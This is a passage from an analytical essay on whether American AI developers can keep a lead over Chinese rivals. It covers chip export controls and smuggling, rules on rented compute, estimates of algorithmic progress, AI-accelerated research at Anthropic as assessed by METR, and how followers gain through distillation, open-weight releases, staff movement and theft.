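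In January 2026, the US government allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, under certain conditions. Exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short, and Chinese buyers had to accept compliance checks and independent testing of the chips in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argued that allowing the sales sent mixed signals, since Congress was considering limits on remote access to similar chips. But Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200, to protect its own chip industry. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, which fall just below the export limits.

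ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia, and the US Commerce Department returned every application without acting on it. Those chips would have added about a quarter to China's 2026 total. That would have cut a nine-to-one American advantage to about seven to one and, on the square-root rule, the advantage in research pace from 3 times to 2.7 times. So a very large sale can have a modest effect on the overall pace, although it would matter much more to the two companies that received the chips.

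Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated it in two ways. The first started with nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations described as missing or allegedly diverted by the end of 2025. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised that figure to about 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because investigators may have detected anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of the trade.

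Newer evidence points towards the higher numbers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) claim in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. For comparison, OpenAI's entire fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. All three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells the detailed data behind this claim. The public trade statistics they cite also include ordinary servers, but the average prices suggest that many of the shipments contain AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

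Enforcement can reduce this trade. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. The United States is also sending more export-control officers abroad. It had eight in 2025, planned to have 20 by the end of 2026, and hoped for 65 a year later if Congress approved the money, according to 정 (2026), *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*.

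### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies have also been able to legally rent chips they are not allowed to buy, because American law restricted where a chip went but not who used it over the internet. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit this. A foreign data centre now needs a licence to give a Chinese-owned company access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

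ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters. In its model, every ten percentage points of this rented compute that the rule stops would put the growth of China's frontier compute slightly more than a month behind by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would therefore require stopping roughly half of it. ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect on the models, since followers can still copy methods and distil leading models.

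Chinese developers expect delays. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* quotes Tencent's president as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Zhipu planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but may not release it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that its major releases might come more than a year apart, instead of every six months, if it lost all its overseas compute. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

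The rule has gaps. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, much of the compute there could escape the rule. The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

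Political will to maintain export controls is also uncertain. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a company that investigators suspect of diverting chips. President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, and it did so within two weeks. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group thinks Washington is more likely to take a middle path than to bargain over the controls with Beijing or enforce them robustly. A hardware lead that depends on export controls can therefore shrink for reasons unrelated to AI.

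### Chinese chips, electricity and money

China cannot yet replace these chips. Its manufacturers lack the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and they cannot produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate. Even on these assumptions, the total computing power Huawei produces would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 4 and then 2 per cent, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026.

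Chinese production is still improving. Huawei says the Ascend 960DT, a new chip for training AI models, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, raised its monthly capacity by about 10 per cent in the year to September 2026, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. That figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is weak evidence about capacity for the most advanced ones.

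China has a large advantage in electricity, which JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls its "expanding edge". AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that this matters little while China is short of chips, because a data centre needs power only for the chips it has. American companies can get chips more easily than power. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in two years, and companies that want to keep growing at that rate face logistical and political obstacles to building in the United States. If China could make or buy enough chips, its power supply might let it install them faster than American companies could.

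American AI companies currently have more money to spend on compute than Chinese ones. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In testimony to Congress, Chan argued that scarce compute and capital are among the reasons Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models, adoption and robots. But the larger ones, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, can fund AI from their other businesses, and the Chinese state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips.

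### Whether controls protect the lead or build a competitor

Anthropic argues that the controls work, and that closing the remaining routes to American chips and models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It points out that Beijing began its big programmes for domestic chips years before the controls and has still not caught up. Huang has argued for selling China more chips so that its developers stay dependent on American technology. Anthropic and Nvidia each have a commercial interest in their position, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

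Some evidence supports the claim that export controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. After the United States tightened its restrictions on the H20, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by rated performance. The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies now treat domestic chips as a priority rather than a back-up plan. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes an analyst who thinks a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up this change.

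However, selling China more American chips would not necessarily slow the growth of its own chip industry. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 even when Washington allowed them, which suggests that it intends to protect Chinese chipmakers regardless. The Institute for Progress expects American sales to add to China's total compute instead of displacing domestic chips, because Beijing can require Chinese companies to keep buying domestic ones. Controls on chipmaking machines also hold Chinese manufacturers back directly, however controls on finished chips affect demand for Chinese chips.

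Export controls could preserve an American lead if human-level AI arrives this decade. AI Futures Project thinks China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing the controls poorly, and that firm enforcement, extended to equipment and components, could delay this until the late 2030s. If human-level AI takes until the 2030s, the same forecasters think China will be in a strong position.

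Even controls that worked perfectly would not specifically favour careful developers, because they would slow a careful Chinese company as much as a careless one. If Chinese tenants leave data centres in Malaysia, American customers may take over the chips, as Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* predicts. That could help a careful company or the American rival a few months behind it.

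## Algorithmic progress: why the same capability gets cheaper, and whom that helps

A developer that cannot get more chips may still catch up, because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If a new training method produces an equally good model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Researchers multiply a developer's compute by its gain in efficiency to get its effective compute, so tripling efficiency raises effective compute as much as tripling the number of chips.

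Some gains come from new neural network designs. For example, the transformer, which is behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. Other gains come from filtering the training data or training models to reason before they answer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls all of this "software progress" because better data may account for most of the gains.

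### How fast the cost falls

One way to measure efficiency is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt 15 published models and found that matching AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the target. Better methods look unimportant if early models could have reached the target with a little more compute, but seem to explain almost everything if those models might have needed an enormous amount.

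The most cited estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. This figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Amodei guessed a rate of about fourfold a year in 2025, and that Gundlach and colleagues inferred about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

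| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI's paper of December 2025, main method | Quality of methods across many benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| The same paper, simpler method | Cheapest model at each level of capability | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess for all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
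| MIRI, December 2025 | Cheapest model at each test score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |

The December 2025 paper is by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which also introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their main estimate assumes that

capability = a × ln(compute) + b,

where b is the quality of a developer's methods and a is how much capability extra compute buys. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/a). Any error in a therefore ends up in the exponent. Halving a would turn a sixfold yearly gain into a 36-fold one, and doubling it would leave only 2.4-fold. They had just 12 models from which to estimate a, all from Meta's Llama families, so the range is very wide.

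The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis groups models by their score on the Artificial Analysis index and tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each score. That compute fell 16-fold per year when taking the median across scores, and nearly 60-fold when using a weighted average.

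Much of the difference between three and sixty comes from measuring different things. A developer at the frontier must discover how to reach a new capability, while a follower can use what others have already found, including training data produced by stronger models. MIRI's method counts all of these gains, along with improvements in the later stages of training. It is therefore closer to what a careful leader needs to know about its rivals, but its estimates are uncertain. Results for individual scores range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Newer models are also more likely to be tuned to the tests, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer.

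*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* predicted that the cost of matching one strong DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in a year. In the discussion of the post, a critic who called its method unreliable still predicted a fall of about 13-fold. Two Alibaba models also support a rate well above threefold a year. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

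### How long a follower needs

These rates can be turned into a rough catch-up time. Suppose a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute and equally good methods. Its compute grows c-fold a year and its efficiency g-fold. After t years, its effective compute is (cg)^t/k of what the leader has today, and it matches the leader's present capability when that fraction reaches 1. Solving for t gives

t = ln k / (ln c + ln g).

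This is the leader's lead in years. Parrack estimates that America has a ninefold advantage in compute over China. With k = 9, c = 5 and g = 3, the follower needs 2.20/(1.61 + 1.10) = 0.81 years, or 9.7 months. If the follower's compute does not grow, ln c is zero and it needs two years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Follower's compute grows fivefold a year | Follower's compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|
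| 3 times | 9.7 months | 24 months |
| 6 times | 7.8 months | 14.7 months |
| 16 times | 6.0 months | 9.5 months |
| 60 times | 4.6 months | 6.4 months |

Freezing a follower's compute lengthens the lead by 14 months if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but by less than two months if it improves 60-fold each year. The value of export controls therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers know only to within a factor of about 20.

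The formula is a simplified illustration. It assumes that growth is steady, that capability depends only on effective compute, and that both sides spend the same share of their compute on training. Using Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to one between individual companies, instead of nine to one between countries, lowers the first answer from 9.7 months to about 5.5.

The formula also assumes that a method helps small and large developers equally, but experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) give a reason to doubt this. Transformers needed 6.3 times less compute than LSTMs to do equally well at a budget of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times less at a budget 30 times larger. If that trend holds, the gain from the same switch would be about 2.5 times smaller for a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute. The study attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured,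 on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Other improvements were small and helped about equally at every scale, so a smaller developer should lose little on those.

These experiments used tiny amounts of compute, and applying their results to modern training runs means extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. They also leave out gains from better data. But if the pattern holds, followers catch up more slowly than the table implies when progress comes from methods that help mainly at large scale.

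### Wider access and a higher frontier

Efficiency gains help the leader as well as followers, so they do not by themselves let a follower overtake. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of better methods. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability, and the performance effect lets each developer get further with the compute it already has. Suppose the leader has nine units of compute, the follower has one, and a certain capability requires nine. If efficiency rises ninefold for everyone, the follower can reach that capability, but the leader can now do what would previously have taken 81 units.

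A careful leader can benefit from this pattern because it meets each new danger first and has some time to prepare before other developers reach the same capability. It could also use its stronger systems for defence. But the access effect keeps adding developers, and the leader's plan has to deal with all of them. With c at 5 and g at 3, even a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present capability in about two and a half years.

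A leader that stops to do safety work gives up the performance effect while it waits. The access effect continues, though perhaps more slowly, since followers would have fewer new discoveries to learn from.

### Keeping methods secret

A leader can try to prevent this by keeping its methods secret. If secrecy keeps the follower's methods a year behind and efficiency triples each year, the follower starts with 1/27 of the leader's effective compute instead of 1/9. If the follower's compute grows fivefold a year, its catch-up time rises from 9.7 months to 14.6, a delay of only about five months. If its compute is frozen, the time rises from two years to three, a delay of a full year. Export controls and secrecy therefore reinforce each other.

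Anthropic already keeps its methods secret partly for this reason. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap".

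Some methods should be easier to protect than others. A new network design can be simple to describe, so one researcher changing jobs may be enough to spread it. Better training data is harder to reproduce from a description. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice tasks they train their models on. A rival that knew exactly what they had done would still have to pay for its own data.

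But even if the leader publishes nothing, a follower learns from the leader's success which direction is worth the money. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. Distillation and theft can also get around secrecy, which is why Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" unless companies become much more secure.

The published estimates cannot show how much developers have gained by keeping their methods secret. At least one of them assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this false assumption could make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress much too high or too low.

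Secrecy also makes a lead harder for outsiders to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR admits that its published report does not give readers the evidence for its conclusions, so they have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Companies that had agreed to slow down together would have the same difficulty checking on each other.

### When AI does the research

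Karnofsky's hope that a small lead could compound rests on automated AI research, in which each better AI model speeds up work on its successor. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, their research output rises in proportion to efficiency, and each doubling of total research takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating, whereas if r is 0.7, each takes 23 per cent longer.

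Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI notes that some assume efficiency improves only threefold a year, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider too conservative. A faster rate would push r up. But if the largest gains come from methods that work only at great scale, AI researchers will need ever larger training runs to find and use them, and a fixed stock of chips will limit their progress. Epoch AI considers this plausible but finds the evidence weak, and AI systems might find ways around the shortage.

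Even a runaway loop would not necessarily lengthen a careful developer's lead. Two developers that follow the same accelerating path six months apart will stay six months apart, although the gap between their systems' capabilities will grow. The leader could do more safety research in those six months, which is much of what Karnofsky wanted from a lead. The lead lengthens only if the leader moves through a given stage faster than the follower later does, perhaps because it has more chips.

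In the meantime, the lead depends heavily on whether the speed-up spreads to the follower. If the leader has the 9.7-month lead from the formula and starts making two years' worth of progress each year, while the follower keeps its old pace, the lead after one year is 21.7 months. If the follower also doubles its pace, the lead falls to 4.9 months.

Benchmarks would be slow to show a growing lead. In the first case, the lag they measure would rise only from 9.7 months to 10.9, because the leader made most of the gains that separate it from its follower recently and quickly. A careful company could have more than twice as much time as it had a year earlier without the public rankings showing it.

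Followers can share in the speed-up by using the leader's products, unless the leader stops them. Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude, and no company has to sell its best internal models to rivals. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model in October 2026 reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

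### The evidence from Anthropic

Such self-reports overstate the gains. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's developers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived, but that the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a survey of 130 employees that March, the median answer was a fourfold gain, and Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower. METR regarded the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence because staff had answered informal polls with little effort. A company also speeds up less than its individual employees do.

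METR relied more on test results. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes its unreleased models, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

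METR guessed, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that figure is right, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than at twice its old pace. Most of the help came from AI systems assisting human researchers, who remained in charge. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

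METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast is less certain than headlines suggest. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the trend in public models hides the change, because the newest internal models show it most clearly. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

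Nobody has published a comparable study of another developer, so the report cannot show whether Anthropic's lead is growing. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. This lower figure is not clear evidence of a growing lead, because METR's explanations for the difference concern measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The flagship releases of November 2026 did not settle the question either.

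METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in the result. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

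Anthropic's competitors are trying to automate research too. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI system that can advance the field by March 2028. If several companies get the same acceleration within a few months of each other, the most careful of them will have more AI labour for safety work but fewer months to use it.

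## How followers learn from the leader: distillation, open release, staff and theft

Chinese developers trail the leading American companies by six or seven months, about half the 13 months that the Institute for Progress would expect from their 16-fold disadvantage in compute. Many analysts attribute the smaller-than-expected gap to fast following, in which a trailing developer makes progress with fewer resources because it can learn from what the leader has already done. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists ride close behind one another to reduce wind resistance.

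How much fast following has to explain depends on which ratio of compute is right. Parrack puts the ratio between individual companies at 3.5 to one. At the same three and a quarter months of lag per halving of compute, that gives a lag of 5.9 months, which leaves almost nothing for fast following to explain. Parrack's ratio is hard to reconcile with the 16-to-one figure, because ChinaTalk says that figure also compares top laboratories and includes the chips Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

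### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, records the responses and trains its own model to imitate the best ones. The responses are valuable because they demonstrate skills that were expensive for the rival to develop. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a reprint from The Economist, reports that American companies spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the training process strengthens whatever worked. A follower that starts from finished solutions can skip much of this trial and error.

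DeepSeek showed how much smaller models can learn from a larger one by training several of Alibaba's Qwen models on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI compared the models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one of science questions (GPQA). Size here means the number of parameters a model uses at each step.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
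| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distilling R1 takes only about four billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Epoch AI thinks another Chinese developer, MiniMax, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

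Results on a few tests exaggerate the benefit of distillation. It reduced the compute these models needed by several orders of magnitude as measured by the MATH benchmark, but only several-fold as measured by GPQA. For broader evidence, Epoch AI looked at Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much data. Distillation was one of several reasons. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

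A distilled model still needs a lot of further training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use copied responses to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which then produces the large gains. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that distillation helps some skills much more than others, and helps most where the follower has not yet built a full training process. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says the result depends partly on how many outputs the follower can collect and how much compute it has to train on them. Tighter export controls on chips should therefore make distillation less useful.

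### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, and the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all considered it a breach of their terms of service. In a disclosure quoted by Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had gone through third parties to hide their access.

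The US government soon made similar accusations. A White House memorandum of 23 April described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China (CNAS 2026). In July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. In September Anthropic raised its own count to more than 180 million messages over five months, which it attributed to five Chinese companies. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them, according to 80,000 Hours.

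On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the US government's most detailed report so far. They said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from some of the most advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Beijing called such claims unfounded and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. It also quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who called the claims "still contested allegations at this point".

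Few of the replies deny that distillation happens. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that it was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise describes distillation as a widely accepted industry practice. Moonshot responded in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

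The figures for Claude come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw the practice. But independent evidence also shows that Chinese developers distil American models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In another paper, Alibaba researchers describe generating training material with GPT-4. Most of the cases Reuters describes involve smaller models, so they can't show how much distilling Claude contributed to a flagship such as Kimi K3.

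The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats Kimi K3's weakness at hacking as a possible sign that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would include few examples of advanced hacking. However, Kimi K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had put less work into hacking.

The steady Chinese lag also has more than one possible explanation. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the best one is a distillation cycle of a few months. But the lag could stay steady without any copying if the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed about the same, and Epoch AI weakly favours that explanation.

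### Attempts to stop it

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect accounts that are collecting training data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the amount distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. The measures may reduce Anthropic's revenue by 5 to 7 per cent.

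Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these safeguards. A grey market in China resells access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some of the resellers also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's responses as training data. Hiding the reasoning gives less protection in programming, because users still need to see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. A follower can check copied code by running it, then improve its own model with reinforcement learning. MiniMax's campaign concentrated on programming by AI agents and Alibaba's on software engineering and other long tasks, and these skills are the most useful for automating AI research.

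Defences against distillation already seem to be slowing some developers. A person familiar with Zhipu told Reuters that they were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was late, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source said they had slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. A leader's defences therefore protect its lead much less if a rival with a nearly equal model lacks similar ones. A careful company can't fix this alone, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a way to coordinate against distillation.

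### Proven methods and second-hand data

A follower can also learn from the leader without using its models. One of the most useful lessons is that an approach works at all. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. Before the launch, DeepSeek had been considering projects as different as nuclear fusion and air taxis.

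Followers can sometimes work out most of a method from little public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, although Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess.

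Epoch AI doubts that copied methods could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests they still have a lot to work out for themselves. Leaders can learn from followers too, since DeepSeek has published ways to make models more efficient that American companies with far more chips can use.

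Training data gets cheaper for companies that wait. AI companies buy specialised datasets and training environments, which are sets of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The leading companies pay a premium for the newest ones, and ChinaTalk says suppliers often sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. In its example of two otherwise identical companies, the one that waits pays a tenth of the price, gets the same benefit from its training and has money left for something else. The discount is illustrative, and ChinaTalk does not measure how much this helps followers catch up.

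Chinese companies could also produce more of this data at home. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, China has plenty of experts who could write it, but developers prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and easier than managing people. If so, blocking distillation would raise followers' costs and delay them, but wouldn't cut them off from good data permanently.

### Open-weight releases

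When a developer releases a model's weights, every other developer can study the model, distil it without limits on access, or train it further. If the released model has skills copied from a closed one, those skills can spread to many other companies. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes Chinese developers allegedly copying from Western frontier models to build open models, which Western companies then legally adapt. A careful American leader may therefore be helping American rivals as well as Chinese ones.

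The largest open models are hard to run, however. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the recommended set-up has 64 or more AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report in which the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the best open model of any size, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Developers with few chips therefore can't take full advantage of an open release, although they can pay someone else to run the model.

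This channel could also narrow. Alibaba has become less willing to release its best models, and Meta has moved back and forth.

### Staff

Researchers who change employers take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them, and those who stay may still discuss it informally with people elsewhere. Staff have moved from OpenAI to smaller developers such as Mistral AI, but the richest companies also hire researchers away from other developers. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living.

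The net effect of staff movement probably varies by country. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, which limits what China gains from returning staff. More than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 had never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford University analysis cited by TIME. Staff movement may matter more among American companies, which often poach one another's researchers. Those companies are also the most likely to be close behind a careful American leader, but ChinaTalk's estimate of the benefit of following does not cover them.

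### Theft of methods and weights

A thief who obtained the weights of the leader's best model would have that model immediately, without paying to train it. If the leader was ahead only because of that model, its lead would disappear. Stolen research secrets would save less time, since the thief would still have to train a model, but they might stay useful for several generations of models.

Public evidence about such thefts is much weaker than the evidence about distillation. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* reports congressional testimony that China is stealing American trade secrets, but the testimony does not show how much of China's progress comes from theft. ChinaTalk lists theft as one way followers catch up quickly, but gives no figure for it. Victims may not detect a theft or may keep it quiet, so the lack of confirmed cases is not very reassuring.

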